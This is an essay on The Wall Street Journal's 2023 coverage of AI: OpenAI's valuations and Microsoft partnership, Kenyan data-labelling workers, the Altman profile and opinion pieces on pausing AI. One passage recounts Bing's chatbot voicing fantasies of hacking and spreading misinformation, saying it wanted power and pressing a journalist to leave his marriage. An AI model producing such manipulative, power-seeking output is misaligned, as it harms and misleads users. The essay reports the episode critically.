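# The Wall Street Journal's Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in 2023

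## The ChatGPT boom and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership in the news pages

The Wall Street Journal is an American daily business and finance newspaper, published in New York since 1889 and owned by News Corp, which the Murdoch family controls. In 2023 it covered artificial intelligence mainly as a business story, reporting who was investing, at what price, and who stood to gain or lose. Most of that coverage was about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The Journal followed OpenAI's share sales and its partnership with Microsoft, profiled its chief executive, Sam Altman, and in November reported that the company's directors had fired Altman and, days later, taken him back. The paper's opinion writers argued over whether governments should slow the technology down.

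The Journal has separate news and opinion staffs, and neither answers to the other. Reporters and their editors produce the news pages under the editor in chief, a post Emma Tucker took up in February 2023. The opinion staff, under Paul Gigot, writes the unsigned editorials, which give the editorial board's view, and publishes signed columns and outside contributions. An editorial that dismisses a danger therefore does not show what the Journal's reporters had found out about it.

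On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. It uses a large language model, a system that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation that would develop safe AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 they added a profit-making arm, because the research needed more money than donors would give. The nonprofit's board controlled both, which was an unusual arrangement. Investors in the new arm bought a claim on its profits, up to a cap, but not control, and the board could dismiss the chief executive without their consent.

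### What OpenAI was worth

On 5 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Creator in Investor Talks at $29 Billion Valuation* (2023) reported that two venture-capital firms, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, were in talks to buy at least $300 million of OpenAI shares, citing "people familiar with the matter". The firms would buy the shares from employees and other existing shareholders in a tender offer, so the money would not go to the company. The valuation was about double the $14 billion of OpenAI's last tender offer, in 2021. OpenAI had so far generated tens of millions of dollars in revenue, and some investors doubted that it could earn much from the technology.

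At that price, $300 million of shares amounts to about 1% of the company, and the $29 billion valuation comes from applying the same price to the other 99%. The unnamed people who pass on such figures are often close to the deal and may benefit from a high published valuation. Other outlets had little to add at first. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI in Talks for $29 Billion Value, WSJ Says* (2023) repeated the figures the same day, citing the Journal. Later reporting supported the Journal's account. According to ForkLog's *Media reports potential rise in OpenAI's valuation to $90 billion*, TechCrunch reported that investors had bought $300 million of shares in April at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. Thrive and Founders Fund were among the buyers.

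Microsoft was spending far more. In January it announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, its third after those of 2019 and 2021. Press reports put the sum at $10 billion over several years. PYMNTS's *Microsoft and OpenAI Growing Tensions Center on Internal Competition* estimated in June that Microsoft had invested at least that much on top of its original $1 billion.

Microsoft's aim in investing became clear on 7 February, when it unveiled a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Joanna Stern, who reviewed consumer technology for the Journal, saw it at the launch and thought it "far too early to call a winner" in the race with Google. But she was confident, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Microsoft’s New OpenAI-Powered Bing*, that "A big change is coming to how we get information". The next day, The Wall Street Journal's podcast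 *Microsoft's New Bing Search, Now With AI From ChatGPT* (2023) featured her conversation with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about challenging Google. This coverage of the launch came before the chatbot's stranger behaviour was known, which emerged only as the public gained access through a waiting list.

On 26 September the Journal reported that OpenAI was discussing another sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, triple the earlier figure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly exploring share sale on an up to $90B valuation* (2023) reported that the company was telling investors it expected $1 billion of revenue that year and many billions more in 2024. In October Fortune (2023) put the valuation under discussion at $86 billion, which would place OpenAI behind only SpaceX and TikTok's parent ByteDance among the most valuable closely held companies.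 After a delay caused by the November crisis, the sale closed at that valuation, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported the following February.

OpenAI's valuation tripled, but it fell relative to revenue. In January buyers were valuing the company at some 300 times everything it had ever earned, and possibly much more. In September the valuation was 80 to 90 times one year's expected revenue. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is based on past results and the second on the company's own forecast. Still, investors had voiced doubts in January about whether anyone would pay for this technology, and within nine months it was fairly clear that people would.

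### "The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom"

The Journal's most substantial business reporting on the boom was *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom*, published on 13 June 2023. Citing people familiar with the companies' dealings, Tom Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman reported that Microsoft and OpenAI praised each other on stage while getting in each other's way in private. The cryptocurrency news site BlockTempo published a Chinese version of nearly the whole story, and Gizmodo quoted several passages from the original.

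Large technology companies normally buy start-ups whose products they want. Microsoft had instead taken a 49% stake in OpenAI, which helped it avoid the attention of antitrust regulators. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* pointed to the same motive. According to Gizmodo's summary of the financial terms, Microsoft would collect a large percentage of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and then a further percentage until its takings reached a cap. Microsoft also supplied the cloud computing on which OpenAI's products ran. The arrangement gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI but not control. Dotan and Seetharaman called it an "open relationship", meaning that it was close but not exclusive.

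OpenAI used its freedom to supply ChatGPT-related technology to Salesforce, an old rival of Microsoft. Salesforce used it in Einstein GPT, a product that wrote marketing emails and competed with features Microsoft had built from the same source. The two partners also competed directly for customers. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, while OpenAI sold the same access itself. Some companies were confused to hear a pitch from OpenAI's sales staff and later another from the Azure team.

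Microsoft's interests conflicted most sharply with OpenAI's in search. Over the preceding year OpenAI had approached several search engines about licensing its products, and DuckDuckGo had used ChatGPT to run a feature called DuckAssist. But DuckDuckGo, like many small engines, relies on Bing for its underlying results, because indexing the web is expensive and Google does not license its own index. When Microsoft launched the new Bing, it changed its terms so that an engine that added an AI chatbot from any supplier would have to pay much higher fees. DuckDuckGo switched DuckAssist off within weeks of announcing it. BlockTempo's version reports both the new terms and the shutdown, but nobody from DuckDuckGo confirms that the fees were the reason. Even so, the terms restricted the market for OpenAI's products, although Microsoft held 49% of the company.

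Some Microsoft employees resented that spending on the company's own AI research had fallen as its investment in OpenAI grew. There were also complaints about access to OpenAI's models. A few teams could see the models' code and weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves), but most had to treat OpenAI "like they would any other outside vendor".

Each company also objected to the other's timing. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice that it would open ChatGPT to the public, while Microsoft's engineers were still working OpenAI's technology into Bing. Some at Microsoft feared that ChatGPT would overshadow their product, and by one measure it did, since the analytics firm YipitData counted nearly twice as many daily search sessions on ChatGPT as on Bing among computer users. Others thought Bing could at least benefit from lessons about how people used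 ChatGPT.

OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slower with Bing, whose new chatbot used an unreleased version of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI would bring out in March. According to the Journal, as quoted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, OpenAI warned of "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more" and said that inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time to reduce. Microsoft launched anyway. Users got inaccurate and sometimes disturbing replies, and the company then limited the length of conversations.

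The evidence for all this is uneven. Much of it was public: Salesforce advertised Einstein GPT, and Bing's users had published their conversations. Dotan and Seetharaman also had people on the record. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had called the arrangement a great partnership in which each side's growth helped the other. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, predicted more conflict because both companies needed to make money from similar products. Readers have to trust the reporters most on the Bing warning. It rests on anonymous sources and makes OpenAI look like the prudent partner, although OpenAI had rushed out its own chatbot a few months earlier. The account is supported by how closely the reported warning fits what then went wrong in public. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech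 Into Bing (Report)* went further than the facts require. Microsoft did not take the advice, but it may have considered it and disagreed.

Three days later, Eric Boyd, the vice president who ran Microsoft's AI platform team, responded for the company in an interview with The Korea Economic Daily. *Microsoft defies media report of issues in tie with OpenAI* (Seo, 2023) reports that Boyd called the relationship very positive and conceded disagreements, but "nothing that's been substantial in any way". He added that Azure's OpenAI service had about 4,500 customers. Boyd rejected the story's tone but did not dispute the Bing warning, the restricted access or the overlapping sales teams. He also had a strong commercial reason to sound content, since his own team sold OpenAI's models.

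Later events supported the reporters' account. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Microsoft was absent from the announcement. In *Stargate Deal Shows Microsoft Drifting Further From OpenAI*, Dotan and Seetharaman (2025) attributed its absence to months of tension. By June, OpenAI's executives were considering accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, according to another Journal report summarised in Quartz's *Things are getting tense between Microsoft and OpenAI*. One dispute was over how large a stake Microsoft should get if OpenAI became a more conventional company.

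The current terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, loosen the partnership further. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* puts Microsoft's current stake at 27%. Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft also builds its own frontier models, which is roughly what its disgruntled researchers had wanted in 2023. The partnership has nonetheless been valuable to Microsoft. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) put Microsoft's income from its OpenAI agreements at $10 billion in a single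 quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue.

### The workers behind the filter

ChatGPT had behaved better than Bing partly because workers in Nairobi had helped filter violence and abuse out of it. In July 2023 the Journal published an investigation of this work, *Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers*, which is listed in Tech Worker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press*. The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode of 11 July, *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), presented the reporter Karen Hao's interviews with the workers.

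OpenAI wanted a filter to block model output describing such things as child abuse or methods of suicide, and it needed labeled examples to train one. Starting in November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an American outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Some passages came from the worst parts of the internet and others from AI systems. About 50 workers read them, up to hundreds a day, and labeled each with a category. The passages were a sentence or two long at first and later ran to five or six paragraphs.

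OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, of which the workers earned between about $1.50 and $3.75, or 12% to 30%. An OpenAI spokesman told the Journal that the company had not known how small the workers' share was. Sama's spokeswoman replied that the fee also covered costs such as infrastructure, and that Sama set pay using a recognised living-wage formula.

Mophat Okinyi (spelled "Mofat Okini" in the podcast's transcript) worked on the sexual material. He told Hao that he could no longer bear to be close to his small stepdaughter because of what he had read, and that his wife left him, saying he had changed. Another worker described nightmares and a fear of people. Sama offered counselling, but Okinyi found it useless. After he had spent eight hours reading such material, a counsellor would ask how his day had been. Sama's spokeswoman said its leaders had not known of the psychological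 effects. The company ended the twelve-month contract after five months because of a dispute over a related project, and later stopped doing content moderation.

Interviews cannot prove that the work broke up Okinyi's marriage, and his wife declined to comment, but the rest of the account is well supported. Three former workers spoke on tape under their own names, an OpenAI research paper described where the passages came from, and both companies responded to the pay figures without disputing them. Time magazine had already reported on the Sama contract in January. Hao added the workers' own account at length and reported what they did next. They had started a union of more than 150 data workers, and on the day of the podcast they petitioned Kenya's parliament to regulate the industry. Hao also pointed out that OpenAI had done most of its safety work in English, so Kenyans who wrote to ChatGPT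 in Swahili were more likely to see the kind of text the workers had worked to remove.

### Extinction as a debate

The other large subject outside the deals was whether AI might one day destroy humanity. This had stopped being a fringe question in May 2023, when Altman and many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it as chief executive of a company that investors would soon value at $86 billion.

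On 8 November, the Journal devoted an article to the question. *Does AI Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity?* (Seay, 2023) presented it as a contest, with the subtitle "Two Sides Square Off". That format is reasonable because specialists do disagree, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular company is doing about the danger, which takes the kind of reporting that Dotan and Seetharaman had done on Bing. Nine days later, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and readers suddenly needed to know how the company's leaders thought about risk.

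### News Corp's interest

While Journal reporters covered OpenAI, the paper's owner, News Corp, was seeking payment from AI companies. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, told an investor conference in March 2023 that News Corp was discussing compensation with an AI firm, which he did not name. "Clearly they are using proprietary content," he said of AI systems, according to Mediaweek's *News Corp in discussions with an AI firm over financial compensation* (2023). In August he made three complaints, quoted in AdNews' *Publishers in backroom negotiations for a slice of rich cash from AI*: AI companies trained their systems on publishers' articles, surfaced individual stories in answer to searches, and blended reporting into summaries so complete that readers might never visit a news site. By 7 September News Corp was in "various negotiations", according to AllSides' *News Corp in negotiations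 with AI companies over content usage* (2023), and Thomson had no plans to sue for the time being. The Journal reported on the $80 billion to $90 billion share sale less than three weeks later.

On 22 May 2024, OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announced an agreement allowing OpenAI to show material from News Corp's publications in answers to users' questions and to use it to improve its products. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI, WSJ Owner News Corp Strike Content Deal* then reported that the deal was worth more than $250 million over five years, in cash and in credits for OpenAI's technology. The Journal's reporters attributed the value of their own parent company's contract to unnamed people familiar with the situation. News Corp has since signed a similar deal with Meta, worth up to $50 million a year, and is suing the AI search company Perplexity.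 News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, calls this a "woo and a sue strategy", as Tobitt (2026) reported in *News Corp CEO Robert Thomson warns AI companies scraping without paying*.

The conflict of interest is real, but it creates more than one incentive. A publisher in talks with OpenAI might prefer gentle coverage of the company, but stories about how much OpenAI is worth could also help it win a larger payment. There is little sign that either incentive affected the reporting. The June 2023 story embarrassed both OpenAI and Microsoft while News Corp was looking for AI customers, and the Journal published its reports on the rift between the two companies in 2025, when OpenAI was already paying the paper's owner.

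## The March 2023 profile of Sam Altman

The Journal published its main profile of Sam Altman, *The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader*, by Berber Jin and Keach Hagey, on 31 March 2023, more than two months before its story on the awkward partnership with Microsoft. Alarm about AI was high at the time. A large group of researchers and technologists had just published the pause letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for two decades, went further, writing in Time that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of the book that grew out of the profile, recalled Yudkowsky's warning.

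Altman, then 37, spoke to Jin and Hagey, who also drew on documents prepared for OpenAI's investors and on people who had worked for him. The article opens in his childhood bedroom in suburban St. Louis, where he sat up late with a Macintosh and realised that computers would one day learn to think. It then compares his stated beliefs about AI with his company's conduct and explains the differences through OpenAI's history.

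Altman said he feared what would happen if companies released AI recklessly, and he thought letting profit drive its development was uniquely dangerous. Yet he had turned a small nonprofit into a company with $13 billion of Microsoft's money, a figure the reporters took from the investor documents. ChatGPT had set off a commercial race, and Google had opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public ten days before the profile appeared. Altman's backers thought his mix of capitalism and social purpose made him the right person to run OpenAI. Others, including some former employees, thought he was too commercially minded and too steeped in Silicon Valley thinking to lead such an important technology.

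The two halves of the contradiction can be reconciled. Someone who expects others to build powerful AI anyway may want a cautious company to get there first, and that company will need more money than donors give. Altman had argued along these lines from the start. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses at length in *OpenAI #16*, Altman persuaded Elon Musk to help fund OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the one to build AI. But the argument works only if something makes the leading company more careful than its rivals. Jin and Hagey described several such restraints, and later disclosures have undermined most of them.

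### "No direct financial stake"

Altman offered his own finances as evidence that profit did not drive him. He told Jin and Hagey that he had taken no direct financial stake in OpenAI, which is very unusual for the founder of a successful start-up. He had a small interest in a venture fund that had invested in the company, but he called it immaterial. Semafor had reported a week earlier, on 24 March, that Altman took no equity when OpenAI added its profit-making arm in 2019, as Sherbrooke Record's *Sam Altman didn't take any equity in OpenAI, report says* (2023) noted. In June he gave much the same answer on stage at a Bloomberg technology conference, Fortune (2023) reported. His indirect interest came through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he was running when he co-founded OpenAI.

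Between those two statements, in May, Altman told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention the exception. Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland three years later. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged the truthfulness of the Senate testimony, according to The Mendocino Voice, and Altman confirmed that he held an interest through Y Combinator. Tech Brew treated this as an admission that he had a stake. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief that Molo had made "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

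Anyone who had read the Journal's profile closely already knew of Altman's interest in OpenAI. Jin and Hagey described it more precisely than Altman did before the Senate, but they repeated his word "immaterial" without a figure to check it against. That description may also be out of date. OpenAI was worth about $29 billion when he used the word and about $850 billion by the time of the trial, so his interest could have grown to up to 29 times its earlier value, before dilution by new investors.

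Altman also personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young AI companies, though the profile's readers could not have known this. OpenAI's investors therefore had no claim on the fund's profits. His directors were surprised to learn of his ownership, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's later reporting. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. OpenAI has called his ownership a temporary legal arrangement, and it moved the fund out of his name in 2024. The summary of Hagey's appearance on the podcast Keen On America described him as owning the fund "despite public claims to the contrary". That is a little unfair, because owning the fund is not the same as owning shares in OpenAI, and Hagey's reporting does not show that he made money from it. The more serious problem is that the directors responsible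 for supervising him did not know he owned it.

Jin and Hagey also reported that Altman had put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to the human lifespan. In 2023 these investments seemed to show his ambition, but they have since raised questions about conflicts of interest. Altman and his venture funds have stakes in some 400 companies, according to a Journal count cited by Fortune (2026), and Forbes values his Helion stake alone at $1.65 billion. Some of these companies have made deals with OpenAI. According to Business Today (2026), citing another Journal report, some of the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 felt that without proper disclosure they could not tell how he might gain from agreements he was making on OpenAI's behalf.

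A chief executive who owns no shares in a company can still profit from its purchases and partnerships. OpenAI's later board tightened its conflict-of-interest rules and set up an audit committee, but never published the details. More may come out if OpenAI goes public. The company has filed confidentially for an offering, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the process to bring closer scrutiny of its dealings with companies in which Altman has invested.

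### The joint safety board

Jin and Hagey also described a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review their products. Its members included Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The board could roll back a release it judged too dangerous. At least on paper, this was a stronger restraint than Altman's lack of shares, because it gave specific people the power to intervene.

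There was already some reason to doubt the board. When Bing's new chatbot gave inappropriate responses in February, Microsoft shortened its conversations but kept it running. A board of executives from two companies in a hurry might settle for similar limits rather than a shutdown.

Hagey later found a worse problem, which the Journal described in a 2025 excerpt from her book. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's nonprofit board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman had also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

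The India test is the better documented of the two. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reported testimony from Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Farrow and Marantz write that Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of it only when an employee took her aside on her way out and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Farrow and Marantz call the product an early version of ChatGPT rather than GPT-4, but the discrepancy does not affect the main point. McCauley told the court, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," Piedmont Exedra reported.

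Altman has denied the general charge. When Molo listed four former colleagues, including Toner and McCauley, who had testified that he lied to them or misled them, he replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. This reply does not address the specific claims. The claim about the three approvals depends mostly on Toner, and Altman could have made an honest mistake about which changes had gone through. It is harder to see how he could have forgotten the India test during hours of briefing. Even if he did not mean to mislead anyone, the arrangement had a flaw that the profile missed. The directors relied on Altman for their knowledge of the safety board, and he was both a member of that board and the executive whose products it reviewed.

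The profile mentions another restraint, from OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. OpenAI promised to stop its own research and assist any other project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, meaning AI that matches or beats people at most tasks. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put this clause at the top of a ranked list of safety demands during the company's negotiations with Microsoft. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman agreed, but Amodei then discovered that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this.

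Amodei now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so he is not a neutral witness. A veto over mergers would also not have stopped OpenAI from abandoning the race. But if his account is right, Microsoft had the power to block a merger, the fullest form of the promised cooperation, well before the profile appeared.

### Musk, rivals and long-term aims

Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its largest early backer, but by March 2023 he and Altman were quarrelling in public. A week before the profile, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023) covered the insult and a report that ChatGPT's success had made Musk "furious". Musk had complained on Twitter in February that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

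Jin and Hagey also described Musk's departure in 2018, when he told the staff that he had a better chance of building artificial general intelligence at Tesla, his car company. A young researcher asked whether he had thought through the safety implications, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave the researcher a trophy, a joke that Altman defended to the Journal as part of OpenAI's culture. TheRouter's *OpenAI Musk Altman Trial Features Donkey Statue as Evidence in Safety Dispute* quotes the judge as saying "I don't want it" when OpenAI's lawyers tried in 2026 to put the trophy, a statue of a donkey, before the jury as evidence.

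The sworn testimony mostly fits the profile's account of a struggle that was only partly about safety. When the founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, Musk insisted on complete control of it. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said something about passing it to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also pointed to a December 2018 email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI had a zero-percent chance of mattering against Google's DeepMind without a complete overhaul, according to Quartz (2026). Musk says he lost confidence in Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, during the negotiations, and that he deserved a larger share as the biggest donor. Mowshowitz, though otherwise scathing about Altman's honesty, finds Altman's account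 of the split more accurate than Musk's.

The profile did not mention the private agreement that helped Altman become chief executive. He had agreed with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to resign if both of them ever thought it necessary. All three confirmed the agreement to Farrow and Marantz, though Altman says he took the job only because they asked him to, and Brockman calls the agreement informal. OpenAI's directors were alarmed when they eventually heard of it.

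Altman told the Journal that his long-term aims were for machines to free people for more creative work and for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, to help those who lost their jobs. He also wanted some form of global governance to oversee AI, and he intended to reduce the power that OpenAI's executives had over the technology. It is hard to know how far to believe him. He at least did not invent his fear of AI to publicize ChatGPT, because in 2015 he had written on his blog that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. By 2025 he was promising readers of the same blog that "We'll all get better stuff". Mowshowitz thinks Altman was candid about the danger for longer than suited his business, but concedes that Altman may have been following his incentives throughout, since talk of a noble and dangerous mission helped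 OpenAI recruit.

The New York Times published a profile of Altman by Cade Metz the same weekend, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Metz visited Altman's ranch and described him as a vegetarian who raised beef cattle, "a man who lives with contradictions". He had also interviewed Altman in 2019, and thought his message had changed little since then, though his words had become bolder. Both profiles focused on Altman's contradictions, which suggests that they were easy to see and that he was comfortable discussing them. Metz gives a better sense of what Altman is like to talk to, but the Journal's article is more useful for understanding how OpenAI worked, because Jin and Hagey asked about money and who had the power to stop a release.

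### From the profile to "The Optimist"

Hagey later expanded the profile into a biography, *The Optimist*, which W. W. Norton published on 20 May 2025. It draws on more than two hundred interviews and covers earlier complaints about Altman at Loopt, his first start-up, and at Y Combinator. Altman had objected to the project because he thought it wrong to credit one person with the work of a whole company, and he considered a biography "a decade or two premature". He cooperated anyway, so The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* says the book could be called the authorised version. Karen Hao, who had reported on ChatGPT's Kenyan workers for the Journal, published a more hostile book about OpenAI on the same day.

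Most critics liked Hagey's biography. Tim Wu called it "No hagiography" in The New York Times Book Review, and James Ball praised it in The Guardian, according to Book Marks' *The Optimist*, while Benjamin Wallace-Wells of The New Yorker found it more conventional than Hao's. The Washington Free Beacon's reviewer, Ian Haworth, admired the research but thought the book still read like an extended newspaper profile, and agreed with Altman that it had come too soon. The mathematician Olle Häggström was more disappointed, arguing in *On Sam Altman* (2025) that a biography should let the reader understand its subject from the inside and that this one did not.

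That may be a fair complaint about the book, but the profile had a different weakness. Jin and Hagey saw by March 2023 that OpenAI's commercial success conflicted with its founding purpose, and they found former employees who said so. But they saw this as a conflict between Altman's ideals and his business, and they mostly let him describe the protections himself. The people closest to him came to doubt his honesty. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before November 2023, so he already had them when the profile appeared. The memos that he and Amodei compiled amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", in Farrow and Marantz's words, quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). A reporter could not easily have obtained such material in the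 spring of 2023, when Altman's colleagues had not yet shared what they knew with one another. After they did, Hagey reported much of what they found, including the false assurance about the safety board, which she had helped introduce to the Journal's readers.

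## The opinion pages on pausing and regulating AI

Jin and Hagey had examined how far OpenAI restrained itself, while writers on the Journal's opinion pages argued about whether outsiders should restrain AI companies. In a long op-ed, three writers asked mostly for wiser ways of thinking. The columnist Peggy Noonan wanted a halt of several years, and the editorial board objected even to a federal agency opening an inquiry.

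### Knowledge without understanding

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, then 99, wrote *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The op-ed, published on 24 February 2023, compares generative AI with the printing press. Printing let scholars share and repeat one another's findings. Enlightenment science then built up knowledge in steps that anyone could test and teach, so people who accepted a result could also see how it was reached.

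A language model answers a question in seconds, but it does not show which sources or what process produced the answer, and its developers cannot fully explain this either. Kissinger and his co-authors concluded that AI adds to human knowledge without adding to human understanding, and that this reverses what science has done since the Enlightenment.

Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views about technology. It gave six plausible titles, but only one was real, and its date was wrong. They expected such confident prose to worsen automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. They also worried about who would control the models, which they said cost more than $1 billion each to train. That figure looks high for the time, since Sam Altman said in April only that GPT-4 had cost more than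 $100 million.

The gap they described is real, but it matters much more in some fields than in others. Two of the AI successes they cite are predicting protein structures and helping with mathematical proofs. A biologist can check a predicted structure by experiment, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line, without knowing how the machine arrived at either. Such checks work badly for a question like how Russia will behave in Europe, which the three men also put to ChatGPT, because nobody can run the experiment. The op-ed is weakest where it draws on quantum theory to suggest that AI systems, by observing so quickly, might speed up the fixing of reality. In physics an "observation" needs no intelligent observer, so an AI's intelligence gives it no special power to do this.

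Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher made modest requests, given their diagnosis. They wanted AI to be safer, more accurate and aligned with human goals, and the people who governed it to be accountable. They also thought ChatGPT should indicate the limits of its knowledge, teachers should train students to question a machine's answers, and societies should decide which questions to reserve for human thought. They believed the technology could no longer be contained and complained that the American government had not faced the coming changes, but they did not propose a law. To limit people's reliance on machines as judges of what is real, they preferred "strong cultural norms, rather than legal enforcement".

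### Noonan's longer pause

Peggy Noonan, a weekly columnist for the Journal and former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan, thought a six-month pause was too short. Her column *A Six-Month AI Pause?* came out at the end of March, in the same week as the Altman profile.

Noonan begins with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. In February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had steered it towards personal subjects and asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the side of a personality that people hide. The chatbot described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It wrote that it wanted to be free and powerful and that it loved Roose, and it pressed him to leave his marriage. Roose could not sleep afterwards. He worried less about factual errors than about AI learning to persuade people to do harm. The exchange reminded Noonan of HAL, the murderous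 computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and she found Microsoft's response breezy.

Roose's exchange with Bing suggests that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it could not predict. It is poor evidence that Bing wanted anything, because a language model tends to continue a conversation in the direction its user pushes it, and Roose had asked for a dark side. Noonan could have made more of Bing's unpredictability a few months later, when the Journal's own reporters revealed that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing.

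Next she quotes the February op-ed's questions about whether people can completely control the technology and whether malice might emerge in it, crediting them to Kissinger alone. She doesn't mention Schmidt, who had run one of the companies she goes on to condemn, or the op-ed's preference for norms over law.

She then turns to the week's news. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had told CBS News that he once expected the technology to take another 20 to 50 years. Asked whether it could wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". Hinton worked for Google at the time and left in May to speak more freely about the dangers.

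The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. More than 1,000 people had signed it, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They said labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly on their own. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit. Noonan quotes with approval the letter's demand that society not delegate such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

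Noonan herself argues that the people who built the internet are now setting the moral limits of AI because they are the ones building it, and that their record makes them unfit to do so. Her first example is Meta. As the Journal had reported, the company knew that Instagram was harming some teenage girls, kept its research secret and changed almost nothing. It knew that its algorithms encouraged anger and polarisation, but left them in place for fear of losing users' attention. Noonan also cites accusations that Google engaged in monopolistic practices, tried to hide an accidental exposure of users' data, misled advertisers about its auctions and spied on employees who were organising protests. American courts have since found that Google illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising technology market.

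She concludes that Silicon Valley's leaders are, in general, morally shallow and driven by a need to be rich and powerful, and that some are sociopaths. "AI will be as benign or malignant as its creators," she writes. She therefore argues that development should stop for a few years while the world discusses what to do, perhaps at a "World Congress".

Most of this argument concerns the character of the people building AI, and it does not fit the evidence about the technology very well. Noonan writes at the start of the column that AI is too complex to control and that its makers do not understand how it works. If so, decent people could build a malignant system, and replacing Mark Zuckerberg with someone of better character would not help much. A pause would not improve anyone's character either. After three years the same companies would presumably start again, unless the congress had given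 them rules to follow, and Noonan does not suggest any.

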